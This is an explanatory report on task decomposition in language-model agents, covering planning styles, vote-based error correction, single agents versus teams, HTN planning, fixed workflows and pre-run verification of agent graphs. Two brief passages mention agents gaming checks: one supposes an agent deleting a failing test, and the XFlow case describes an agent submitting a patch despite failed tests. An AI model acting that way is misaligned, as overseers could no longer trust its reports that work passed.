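# How AI agents split complex tasks into subtasks, and how easily people can inspect the result

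## What does it mean for an AI agent to decompose a task?

Decomposing a task means dividing it into subtasks and working out their order and which results each one needs from the others. AI agents built on language models rely on decomposition for most work that takes more than a few steps, such as repairing software or researching a question across many sources. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, traces the idea to two lines of research that predate these agents: the options framework, which bundles many small actions into one longer action, and feudal reinforcement learning, in which a manager sets sub-goals for workers.

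Today, a programmer can write an agent's subtasks in advance, a model can write them when a prompt asks for a plan, or developers can train a model by rewarding it for dividing tasks in ways that lead to right answers. The choice affects what the system costs, how it handles unexpected situations, and how much a person can learn by inspecting it.

### Models, agents and their parts

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text a small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Developers usually put standing instructions at the start of the prompt, in a part called the system prompt. The model's context is everything available to it when it produces its next output, such as instructions, earlier messages and the contents of files. Every model has a limit on how much context it can take.

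The model keeps nothing between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function, f(p) → a, which turns a prompt p into an answer a and retains neither. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software around it sends the earlier messages again each time. Likewise, a plan the model wrote ten steps ago affects the current step only if its text is still in the context, or if ordinary software holds the plan and feeds it to the model piece by piece.

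An agent is a language model run in a loop. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, sends a prompt and reads the action the model chooses. It then carries out that action with a tool, such as a file editor or web browser, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model reports that the task is finished or the loop hits a limit, such as a maximum number of steps. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

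Researchers differ on whether "agent" includes the harness. Van Duijn and colleagues include it, while Chen and colleagues use the word only for the model and its prompting. They separate the two because the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so a good result may be due as much to the harness as to the model.

An agent's planner writes the subtasks, and its executor carries them out. One model often does both jobs, but developers can also split them. Chen and colleagues describe Plan-and-Act, a web-navigation system whose designers trained a separate planner because language models do not reliably write accurate plans without such training.

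An orchestrator is an agent that hands subtasks to other agents, called subagents. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding agent, each subagent starts with a fresh context and returns only its result. If a subagent reads forty files and reports back in a paragraph, the orchestrator receives only the paragraph. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but anyone who reads only the orchestrator's record misses most of the work.

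In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things went. For example, the reward might be 1 if a repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it does not. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The method suits tasks where, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, checking an output is easier than writing a good one from scratch. Its persistent difficulty is credit assignment, which means determining which actions led to the reward when, for example, a series of forty produces only one number. Reinforcement learning for agents treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing each next action in a long series. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts this with older training that optimised single replies.

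### One bug, written three ways

Suppose that a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and that a coding agent receives the report along with access to the program's files. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, set out the plan that several coding agents, among them SWE-agent and OpenHands, carry in their system prompts for jobs like this. As a list, it has four subtasks:

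1. Locate the fault: search for, open and read the files that bear on the report.
2. Reproduce it: write a new test that fails on the program as it stands.
3. Patch it: edit the program's code.
4. Validate the patch: run that test again, then write and run further tests.

A list gives an order without giving the reasons for it. A dependency graph supplies some of them, because an arrow from one subtask to another means that the second cannot start until the first has finished. One reasonable graph for the calendar bug is this:

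```
             +--> reproduce --+
             |                |
locate ------+                +--> validate
             |                |
             +--> patch ------+
```

Here the test and the patch both depend on knowing where the fault is, and validation depends on both. The patch doesn't depend on the test, so two subagents could work on them at the same time, provided that the one writing the test has an unpatched copy of the program. A cautious engineer might want the agent to reproduce the crash before changing the code, since a failing test confirms that it has found the right place. That would add an arrow from "reproduce" to "patch" and turn the graph back into a chain, so a person or a model has to judge which dependencies are real.

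The arrows in such a graph normally never lead back to an earlier subtask. *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (2025) gives the reason: a loop could keep the agent going round for ever. (The mathematical name is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.) Debugging does go round, though. Patches fail and the agent tries again, and code can express that:

```
fault = locate(report)
test = reproduce(report, fault)
problems = None
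for attempt in range(3):
    patch = write_patch(fault, test, problems)
    problems = validate(patch, test)
    if not problems:
        break
```

Each named function stands for a call to a model or a subagent. These lines show that the agent gets at most three attempts, and that each new attempt starts from the problems found in the previous one. The list and the graph show neither fact. In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) find all these notations in use, along with structured text formats such as JSON, and argue that the notation matters because it determines what software can check or edit.

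They also distinguish three things that are easily confused: the reusable template, the structure the agent uses on a given run, and the trace, which records what happened. One successful run in *From Plan to Action* shows how much a trace can differ from its template. The agent opened the faulty file, wrote and ran a failing test, edited the file, spent three steps on a more thorough test, edited the file again to handle unusual cases, and ran the test once more. These nine steps followed the four-part plan, with two rounds of patching and validating, but nobody could have predicted them from the plan alone.

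### The choices every method makes

The oldest distinction between decomposition methods is when the agent chooses its subtasks. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu et al., 2024) distinguishes decomposition-first methods, which write all the subtasks before starting any, from interleaved methods, which produce one or two subtasks at a time and choose the next based on what has happened so far. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) calls these "proactive" and "progressive". Suppose the calendar crash comes from an outdated library and not from the calendar's own code. An interleaved agent can make "update the library" its next subtask, but an agent that planned to patch the calendar's code will fail unless it has an extra mechanism for revising its plan.

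An advantage of planning first is that every subtask stays tied to the original request. Huang and colleagues warn that an interleaved agent can drift away from its goal on a very long run. Chen and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends mostly on how predictable the environment is, because a plan made at the start works well if it still fits the situation many steps later. When planning comes first, either a developer fixes one structure for all users before releasing the system, or the system generates a structure for each new task just before the run begins. Yue and colleagues treat these as separate cases, and changes during the run as a third.

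Methods also differ in how many times they call the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, call a decomposition implicit if planning and solving happen within one call, and explicit if separate calls handle them. A single call can be enough for a school arithmetic problem, but not for repairing the calendar, because the model has to respond to test results that it sees only in a later call.

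Subtasks can form a chain, in which each one uses the output of the one before. They can also form a graph, which allows independent subtasks to run in parallel. LLMCompiler, one of the systems covered in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, arranges tool calls in a graph and runs them in parallel where their dependencies allow. A tree can look like such a graph, but its branches are often alternatives rather than parts of the task. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes search trees whose branches are different routes to an answer, and the system ends up using one of them. Two candidate patches for the calendar would be branches of this kind, but the test and the patch would not, because the repair needs both.

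Finally, a method can restrict the subtasks to a fixed menu or let the model write them freely. With a menu of "search files", "run tests" and "edit file", a developer knows in advance every kind of step that can occur and can test each one, but somebody must foresee what the job will require. A model that writes its own subtasks could add a useful step that a menu for calendar bugs would probably leave out, such as "check whether the billing page uses the same date function", but it could also add a pointless one.

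The first three choices are enough to distinguish five common prompting methods that Liu, Liu and colleagues classify and compare experimentally. In their classification, chain of thought asks the model to reason step by step, while plan-and-solve asks for a plan and its solution in the same reply. ReAct alternates between reasoning and action, and plan-and-execute passes the finished plan to separate calls.

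| Method | When it sets subtasks | Model calls | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | As it goes | One | Chain |
| Plan-and-solve | First | One | Chain |
| ReAct | As it goes | Several | Chain |
| Plan-and-execute | First | Several | Chain |
| Plan-and-execute with a graph | First | Several | Graph |

### Where the subtasks come from

Who or what writes the decomposition is a separate choice. People write it when the system uses hand-written rules. Yang and colleagues' example is a software-writing system that follows the traditional sequence of design, coding, code completion, review and testing. With a fixed sequence, the model does not have to plan, results vary less from run to run, and the designers can add checks for mistakes they know models make. But the sequence stays the same even when a task needs a different one.

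With prompting, the model writes some or all of the subtasks when the task arrives, without changes to the model itself. Each task gets its own decomposition, but the model can make errors that a careful designer would have caught. Yang and colleagues mention skipped subtasks and irrelevant ones.

Training improves a model's decompositions. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model that divides problems among larger ones. The small model outputs three lists: the subtasks in plain English, the worker model assigned to each, and the earlier results each worker may read. For a programming puzzle about arrays, it assigned one model to develop an efficient algorithm and another, which could read the first model's answer, to implement that algorithm in Python. The reward depended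 on whether software could parse the lists and whether the final answer was correct, but not on whether the subtasks made sense to a human reader.

When a decomposition is written as code, the author can be a model rather than a programmer. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes how Claude Code gained the ability in late May 2026 to write its own harness for a task. The model writes a script with commands that start one subagent, run one for each item in a list, or run several at once, and ordinary software then executes the script. Anthropic's documentation describes the difference from ordinary subagents as "who holds the plan". Normally the model chooses turn by turn what to assign next, whereas in a scripted run the loops, branches and intermediate results are in the script. Users can read the script, in some settings before approving the run.

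Many systems combine these sources. Yang and colleagues describe a popular hybrid in which people supply the outline and the model fills in the detail. In the bug-repair agents, for example, developers wrote the four phases and the model chooses which files to open. Training also contributes. When Liu, Dehghan and colleagues deleted the plan from the system prompt, the agents fell back on workflows learned in training, which overlapped with the standard plan to varying degrees.

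### Cost, adaptability and interpretability

This report compares the approaches by their resource use, adaptability and interpretability. Resource use is the labour, computing and money needed to build, train and run a method. Adaptability is how well the method's decompositions suit tasks and events that the designers did not foresee. Interpretability is how well a person can understand what the agent does and why, which depends on whether the decomposition is readable, whether the agent follows it, and whether the stated reasoning reflects how the agent reached its answer.

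An AI agent's plan can be both adaptable and readable, because a neural network can write its plan in English or in code. For example, Claude Code can write a script for a single task that nobody prepared in advance, and a programmer can still read it line by line. The history of language software gives some support to the common belief that developers must give up interpretability to get adaptability. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that early rule-based programs were transparent by design but failed on the ordinary variety of human language, and that the neural networks that replaced them handle this variety but operate largely as black boxes.

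## When does splitting a task help, and when does it hurt?

Splitting a task helps most when each piece needs little information from the others and the system can catch a mistake before it spreads. It hurts when the pieces depend on a shared understanding of the task, because each agent then works from an incomplete version of it. Simple probability explains much of the benefit. The evidence of harm comes mainly from experiments that compare one agent with a team.

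### How errors compound

Suppose that a task has n steps, that an agent gets each step right with probability p, and that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The task succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. An agent that is right 99% of the time gets through a hundred steps about 37% of the time. At 90% per step, the figure is about 0.003%, or one run in 38,000. (This assumes that any single error is fatal. A coding agent that sees a failed test and tries again has better odds.)

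If the task is split into a hundred separate calls to the model, every step still has to be right, so this arithmetic stays the same. But splitting may raise p, because each call has less text that could confuse the model. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles, includes a baseline method in which each call sees only the current position and makes one move, so muddled reasoning from earlier moves can't build up in the context. A wrong move still does damage, because the next call starts from the position it produced. To do better, the system has to correct errors as they happen.

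### Voting on small steps

One way to correct a step is to ask for it several times. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) sample answers until one has k more votes than any other.

Suppose a step has only two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability p. Any sequence of votes that elects the right answer contains exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. Turning every right vote into a wrong one, and every wrong vote into a right one, produces a sequence that elects the wrong answer. This mirror image is less likely than the original by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k whenever p is above one half. Every sequence that elects the right answer has such a mirror image, so the chance of success is:

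```
P(step succeeds) = 1 / (1 + ((1 - p) / p)^k)
```

With p = 0.9, the odds that a single answer is right are 9 to 1. A required lead of three votes raises them to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. Over a hundred steps the difference is very large:

| Lead required (k) | One step succeeds | All 100 steps succeed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 90% | 0.003% | 1 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 29% | 2.4 |
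| 3 | 99.86% | 87% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 99.98% | 98% | 5.0 |

With fewer than four times as many calls, the chance of success rises from near zero to 87%. Longer tasks need a larger lead, k, but Meyerson and colleagues show that the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

This works only if the steps are small. If each call attempted all hundred steps, only one attempt in 38,000 would be entirely right, and a vote would need a huge number of samples before the right answer appeared even twice. In general, the computation needed for reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call.

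The formula also assumes that repeated attempts at a step are independent, and the calculation for the whole task assumes that every step is equally hard. Language models can violate both assumptions, because an odd feature of a prompt may mislead every sample in the same way. If one step in the hundred is so confusing that the model gets it right only 40% of the time, then with k = 3 that step succeeds about 23% of the time, and the whole task can't succeed more often than that. Raising k to 10 cuts the figure to under 2%, because voting favours the more common answer. Yang and colleagues raise the same objection to voting methods in general, which go wrong when a mistaken line of reasoning is popular.

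### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested their method on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier tests, language models usually managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and almost never more. Meyerson and colleagues used twenty disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

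MAKER made a separate set of calls for each move. Each call received a written strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position. An answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted. MAKER also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, the small pieces in which models read and write text. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

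A lead of two (k = 2) would have been risky. At one error per thousand answers, the formula gives about a 35% chance of finishing a million moves with k = 2, compared with about 99.9% with k = 3.

Even so, the run needed more than three million answers, so the choice of model mattered a great deal. The researchers measured error rates on a sample of moves to project the cost of the full run. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost by thousands of dollars, although another model cost less per token and a third made fewer errors. An open model had an even lower projected cost, but its hosting service was less reliable.

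The experiment also tested the independence assumption, with mixed results. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. In the full run, if errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the researchers counted long and badly formatted answers, and lower when they discarded them. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. The method handled these difficult moves, but the run would probably have ended if the model had favoured a wrong answer on any move.

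These results concern carrying out a plan, because people supplied the strategy and defined the steps. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle; they chose it as a clean test of reliability. Each Hanoi move has one right answer, which makes votes easy to compare. A task like "Patch the calendar program" has many right answers that are written differently, so a system would need another way to recognise agreement, or a test to run. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early work on multiplying large numbers, in which agents also propose the subtasks and vote on them. They leave open which important tasks can't readily be divided into such small steps.

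### Computing where to cut

In most systems, a person or a model chooses the subtasks by judgement. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating the subtasks from the task's constraints, the rules about which choices can go together.

In their example, Alice needs separate meetings with Bob and Charlie. Alice and Charlie are each free in the morning at one office and in the afternoon at another, but Bob is free only in the afternoon. The time chosen for one meeting can rule out the other, even though writing the two invitations looks like two independent subtasks. If an agent schedules Charlie first and picks the afternoon, Alice can no longer meet Bob.

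The method, called ACONIC, turns such a task into yes-or-no variables, such as "Alice is at this office in the morning". It then draws a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that appear in the same constraint. An algorithm uses this graph to sort the variables into overlapping groups, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. Every constraint must fit inside at least one bag, and the bags that contain a given variable must form a connected part of the tree. Under these conditions, solutions to the bags combine into a solution to the whole task if they agree on the variables they share.

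The graph's treewidth measures the task's difficulty. It is one less than the size of the largest bag in the arrangement that keeps that bag as small as possible. If ten variables form a chain, in which each constrains only its neighbours, the treewidth is 1 and the task divides easily. If all ten constrain one another, the treewidth is 9 and there is no useful way to split the task.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on SAT-Bench, a set of logic problems written as stories. The ordinary agent saw all of a story's conditions in every round, while the ACONIC agent saw only the conditions in the bag where its current answer broke a rule. ACONIC raised the completion rate from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama-3-70B. On Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries, ACONIC's accuracy was 56.1%, against 50.7% for a prompting method that explores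 several lines of reasoning.

Both models are now old, and the method has limited practical use. Once someone has translated a task into formal constraints, ordinary software can often solve it without a language model, as Zhou and colleagues say of SAT-Bench. Many everyday tasks are too ambiguous to translate completely. But designers can still use the underlying idea without the algorithm. Before splitting a task, they can look for decisions that affect several subtasks and keep those decisions with one agent.

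### What splitting costs

A single agent has the whole history of its work in one context. An orchestrator has to compress that history into a message for each subagent, and it may leave out something that matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss part of a "coordination tax".

*A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026), which draws on Anthropic's work with retailers and other companies, gives an example from online shopping. A customer's return may involve the order history, the current cart and the product catalogue. If each belongs to a different subagent, the company must either give every subagent access to everything or hand the task over partway through. A handoff can use several times as many tokens and add seconds to the reply.

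Splitting can also create work. In a Minecraft planning test by Kim and colleagues, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A team of agents assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

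Finally, the results of the subtasks have to be combined. Yang and colleagues warn that subtasks done in parallel can produce conflicting conclusions. For example, one subagent working on the calendar program might write a test that expects an error message for 29 February in an ordinary year, while another writes a patch that moves the date to 1 March. Either choice is reasonable, but the patch fails the test.

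### Single agents against teams

Comparing agents with teams is difficult because teams usually use more computing power, which can improve results by itself. Kim and colleagues tried to control for this by giving both the same tools and instructions and matching the maximum number of rounds of work. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. Besides a single agent, there were four kinds of team:

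- independent agents, whose outputs the system simply joined together
- a centralised team under an orchestrator
- a decentralised team whose members debated with one another
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some discussion between members

The results depended heavily on the task. The table gives the change in average score relative to a single agent.

| Task set | Change with a team |
|---|---|
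| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% (independent) to +9% (decentralised) |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% (centralised), +2% (independent) |
| Software repair | −15% to −2% |
| Minecraft planning | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, team members could search different sources at the same time, while a single agent went through them in turn and covered less material. The centralised team's average score was 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for the single agent. In Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than the single agent. The independent agents scored 17.0%, compared with the single agent's 56.8%.

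Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to help when a single agent solved fewer than about 45% of the tasks, and to hurt when it solved more. They present this as a rule of thumb, and the statistical effect behind it disappears when they apply one of their stricter corrections.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in customer service. They registered their plan publicly before running about 7,950 simulated conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers. They compared a single agent with a team of three agents running on the same model: an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, a database agent that used the tools, and an adviser on company policy. The team could write four times as many tokens as the single agent wrote in a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile).

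The team still did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and industry that passed the researchers' technical checks, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, it lost by an average of 28 percentage points. In the two cases where the 45% rule clearly predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. When the researchers removed the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

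A flaw in the team's design makes these losses hard to generalise. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools. As a result, the database agent carried out only 25% of the orchestrator's 2,744 orders to change records exactly as written, and 13% of the orders named a tool that didn't exist. In a small trial after the main experiment, showing the orchestrator the tool descriptions raised the share carried out exactly as written to 72%. Yang and Shi had planned to rerun the experiment after such a fix but did not. The results also depended on which model played the simulated customer. In the one tied case, the team won by 10 points when a different model played that role.

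Simpler designs also tend to do better in other studies that account for computing costs. Yang and Shi cite an experiment by Tran and Kiela (2026), who gave single agents and teams equal reasoning budgets. The single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. Yang and Shi also cite a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in which automatically designed teams cost up to ten times as much as taking five answers from one model and choosing the most common, but mostly did worse.

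Using a team of agents needs a specific reason, such as sources that several agents can search at once. Even then, the agents' work needs checking. Kim and colleagues estimate from the runs' records that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when an orchestrator checked results. On a simpler measure, teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

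### Anthropic's advice to use fewer subagents

Anthropic, which offers subagents in its own products, reached a similar view from its work with customers. Its *Building agents* (2026) advises companies to consider merging many of their subagents back into one main agent. That agent would have "skills", sets of instructions that it loads only when a task calls for them, so it would get specialist guidance without handing the conversation to another agent.

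The advice is based on a comparison of three designs across several companies: one agent with all its instructions in one long prompt, an orchestrator with subagents, and one agent with skills. The agent with skills frequently gave the best quality, often at a lower cost and with less delay. One company had found that a dozen specialist subagents made its customer-facing agent slow and its tone inconsistent. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, reports that another customer measured about twice the speed of its earlier multi-agent system.

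This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. Anthropic does not name the customers, and Shazal and Koen, who described the same comparison in September, gave no scores. They also wrote that the single agent had won "consistently", which the October article softened to "frequently". Still, Anthropic's explanation is plausible. It observes that companies often give each department its own subagent, so the system copies the organisation chart instead of the structure of the customer's problem. KIberblick adds a related failure from the same article, in which each department tests and improves its own part but nobody measures the overall result.

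Anthropic still recommends subagents in three situations. The first is when a single agent performs measurably worse because its context is too full. Long coding sessions can cause this, as Anthropic noted in its April guide to subagents. The second is when several tasks can run in parallel and the system can discard their working notes afterwards. The third is when one agent has trouble choosing between its tools or has conflicting instructions.

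Shazal and Koen give deep research as a typical good use of subagents, because the orchestrator needs the subagent's short answer but not the documents and dead ends behind it. For services such as pharmacies that already run a dedicated agent with its own legal safeguards, they instead suggest transferring the customer to that agent until the task is done, because relaying every message through an orchestrator makes each exchange worse.

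## How do hand-written rules split a task?

The classic way to split a task with hand-written rules is hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which dates from the mid-1970s. Most rule-based agents today use a simpler method, in which ordinary code sets the order of the steps and a language model carries them out.

### Hierarchical task networks

An HTN planner works mainly with two kinds of task. A primitive task is an action the system can take directly, such as opening a file. A compound task, such as repairing a bug, is too large for any single action. A method is a rule for replacing one compound task with subtasks, and its precondition states when the rule applies. The planner keeps applying methods until only primitive tasks remain. In *UMCP*, Erol, Hendler and Nau formalised this procedure and proved that any plan it returns accomplishes the task, and that it fails only when the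 methods allow no plan.

Three methods are enough for a small version of the calendar repair. The names with hyphens are primitive actions.

```
repair(bug)
  if   the fault has a known location
  do   reproduce(bug), patch(bug), run-all-tests

reproduce(bug)
  if   the report includes an input that causes the crash
  do   write-test, run-test

patch(bug)
  if   the fault is in the program's own code
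  do   open-file, edit-file, run-test
```

Suppose the planner starts with two facts: the fault is in the calendar's own code, and the report includes the date 29 February. The task list then changes like this:

```
repair(bug)
reproduce(bug), patch(bug), run-all-tests
write-test, run-test, patch(bug), run-all-tests
write-test, run-test, open-file, edit-file, run-test, run-all-tests
```

On each line, the planner takes the first compound task, finds a method whose precondition holds, and replaces the task with that method's subtasks. The last line contains only actions, so it is the plan. The planner in *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2011) works this way, expanding tasks in the order the system will carry them out, so it can track what will be true at each point. If two methods fit the same task, SHOP2 picks one and goes back to try the other if the first leads to a dead end.

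Now suppose that the fault is in an outdated library. The planner expands the first two tasks as before, but the only method for patch(bug) requires a fault in the program's own code. There is no earlier choice to revisit, so the search ends without a plan. This would happen even if the system had an "update-library" action, because no method mentions it. Somebody has to write a fourth method:

```
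patch(bug)
  if   the fault is in an outdated library
  do   update-library, run-test
```

This strictness can be useful. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gives the example of a traveller who wants to be in New York but has no driving licence. A planner that accepts any route to the goal might propose learning to drive. An HTN planner won't, unless someone has written a method that includes driving lessons. Similarly, an agent could get rid of a failing test by deleting it, but no plan built from the methods above can contain that step.

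Methods can also leave the order of some subtasks open. The planner then has to detect conflicts, such as patching the program before the new test has failed on the old version. NOAH, one of the first HTN planners, introduced components called critics that find such conflicts and resolve them, for example by requiring one subtask to come before another.

HTN planners require every action to have a predictable effect. Nobody can specify the effect of "edit-file" precisely in advance, because it depends on new code that the plan doesn't contain. A language model can write that code, which is why developers now combine models with looser kinds of rules.

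### Letting code set the order

In a fixed workflow, developers write the sequence of steps, the branches and the retries. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model does its part of each step but does not control the overall order. Anthropic similarly distinguishes "workflows", which follow predefined code paths, from "agents", which direct their own process. Agentless, a well-known bug-repair workflow, has three stages: finding the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. Developers can also put a check, called a gate, between two stages to keep mistakes from reaching the next one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a gate can be ordinary code or another call to a model.

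A state machine is a set of named states with a list of permitted moves between them, including moves back to an earlier state. *Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-repair agent from Fujitsu with eight states, or phases, and fifteen permitted moves. The phases include reproducing the bug, writing a test that fails, locating the code, fixing it and verifying the patch. The agent can leave a phase by succeeding or by giving up, and the software looks up what comes next for each outcome. At each change of phase, the agent writes a memo that passes on the evidence.

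Game and robot developers widely use behaviour trees, which combine steps using a few kinds of control node. A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A fallback node tries its branches in order until one succeeds. For the calendar, a fallback node might try patching the program's own code, then updating the library, then asking a person. An HTN planner searches for a complete plan before acting, whereas a behaviour tree reacts to each success or failure as it happens.

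A standard operating procedure is the routine an organisation follows for a recurring job. MetaGPT, a system for writing software, turns such procedures into a pipeline of agents with specialised roles. Years earlier, Nau and colleagues had called hierarchical task network (HTN) methods standard operating procedures. But a procedure can also exist only as text in a prompt, and then the model may not follow it.

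### Enforced rules and advisory instructions

A developer can write "Run the tests before you submit the patch" in the system prompt or make it a condition in the code that handles submissions. The agent can ignore an instruction in the prompt, but if the condition is in the code, it can't submit until the tests have run.

*XFlow* (2026), which presents a system for programming agent workflows, describes a small coding agent that was repairing a login form and stored a field's maximum length as text instead of a number. The agent submitted the patch even though the local tests had failed. With XFlow, the software blocked the submission and sent back feedback. On its second attempt, the agent kept the length as a number, and the patch passed the official tests. The system's developers picked this single case, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it helps.

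Many systems mix the two kinds of rule. In Kozuchi Agent, software checks every reply from the model and executes only those that contain exactly one valid action. It also blocks moves between phases that the rules don't permit. The agent's 14 "skills", by contrast, are guidance that the software adds to the prompt when relevant to the current phase. Bahrami and colleagues can tell whether the model followed this guidance only by checking the trace afterwards. A later section discusses how often agents follow advisory plans.

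Enforcing a rule also doesn't guarantee good work, because the condition it checks may be too weak. For example, a rule that requires a patch to pass tests will let a bad patch through if the tests miss the problem, and the agent may have written those tests itself.

### What software can check before a run

When code sets the order of steps, other software can examine it without calling the model. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts the graph of steps from four popular agent frameworks. In its example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. The agent still handles urgent emails, so testing could miss the fault. The tool finds the dead end and prints the route that leads to it.

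Most of these checks are simple searches of the graph:

- **Can the run reach an exit?** The tool works backwards from the exits. Any step that a run can reach but that this backward search doesn't find is a trap.
- **Does a person always approve a sensitive action?** The tool removes every approval step from the graph. If the run can still reach the action, some route avoids approval.
- **Can steps happen in a forbidden order?** To check that no patch goes out untested, the tool can pair each step with a note of whether the tests have run. If it can reach the "submit" step with the note still at "no", the workflow allows the forbidden order.

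The checks took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 steps. Xavier and colleagues built 18 sample workflows and found that 27% had dead ends or exits that no run could reach. They warn that these samples don't show how common such faults are in real products. If a framework lets an agent change its own workflow during a run, the software has to repeat the checks on the new version.

Termination is harder, because a loop between patching and validating may have an exit that the run never reaches if validation keeps failing. Limiting attempts or time solves this in practice. For example, Kozuchi Agent's configuration allows at most 1,000 steps and six hours per bug.

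HTN planning has a similar problem when searching for a plan. Erol and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of methods, whether a plan exists. They also found restrictions that make the question decidable. One restriction gives each task a level, with actions at level 0, and lets methods replace a task only with tasks at lower levels. In the calendar example, reproduce(bug) and patch(bug) can be at level 1 and repair(bug) at level 2, so the expansion has to end. A method that replaced patch(bug) with "edit-file, run-test, patch(bug)" would break the rule, because patch(bug) would need a lower level than its own.

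Some tools try to check more than the order of steps. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each step one condition that must hold before it and another that should hold after it. It then uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to confirm that earlier steps establish what each later step needs. In the calendar workflow, this could reveal that validation requires a failing test that no earlier step produces. The proof explicitly assumes that the model can complete any step that starts under the right conditions. In practice, a language model also writes the conditions, based on each step's instructions.

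Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 50 hard software repairs and 100 questions about AI research papers. Across five models, workflows that passed the check did about 12% better on average than those that failed. So the check detects something that matters, although a workflow that fails it may still produce the right answer.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, notes that exhaustive checks also need a lot of computation as the number of possible situations grows. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion combinations. Some tools therefore examine runs only up to a fixed limit. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that such a check can't establish that runs without a limit will keep making progress, or that the agents are doing the right task.

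None of this shows what happens inside the model. Kozuchi Agent failed to fix 126 of its 500 test bugs, and in 91% of those failures the patch applied cleanly to the program but didn't make the hidden tests pass. The phase graph shows when the agent made its edit, but not why the model chose the wrong one. The agent writes a rationale next to each action, but Bahrami and colleagues treat it as ordinary text, not as a faithful record of the model's reasoning.

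### Fixed workflows against freer agents

The broadest comparison comes from software repair. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) classified the systems entered by July 2025 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs. This table leaves out 16 entries with too little public information.

| What decides the order of steps | Agents | Entries | Median solved | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
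| Code, in a fixed sequence | None | 14 | 24.7% | 50.8% |
| Code, in a fixed sequence | One | 4 | 53.7% | 68.2% |
| Code, in a fixed sequence | Several | 5 | 63.4% | 75.2% |
| The model, within human-made stages | One | 10 | 56.0% | 70.8% |
| The model, within human-made stages | Several | 15 | 40.6% | 74.4% |
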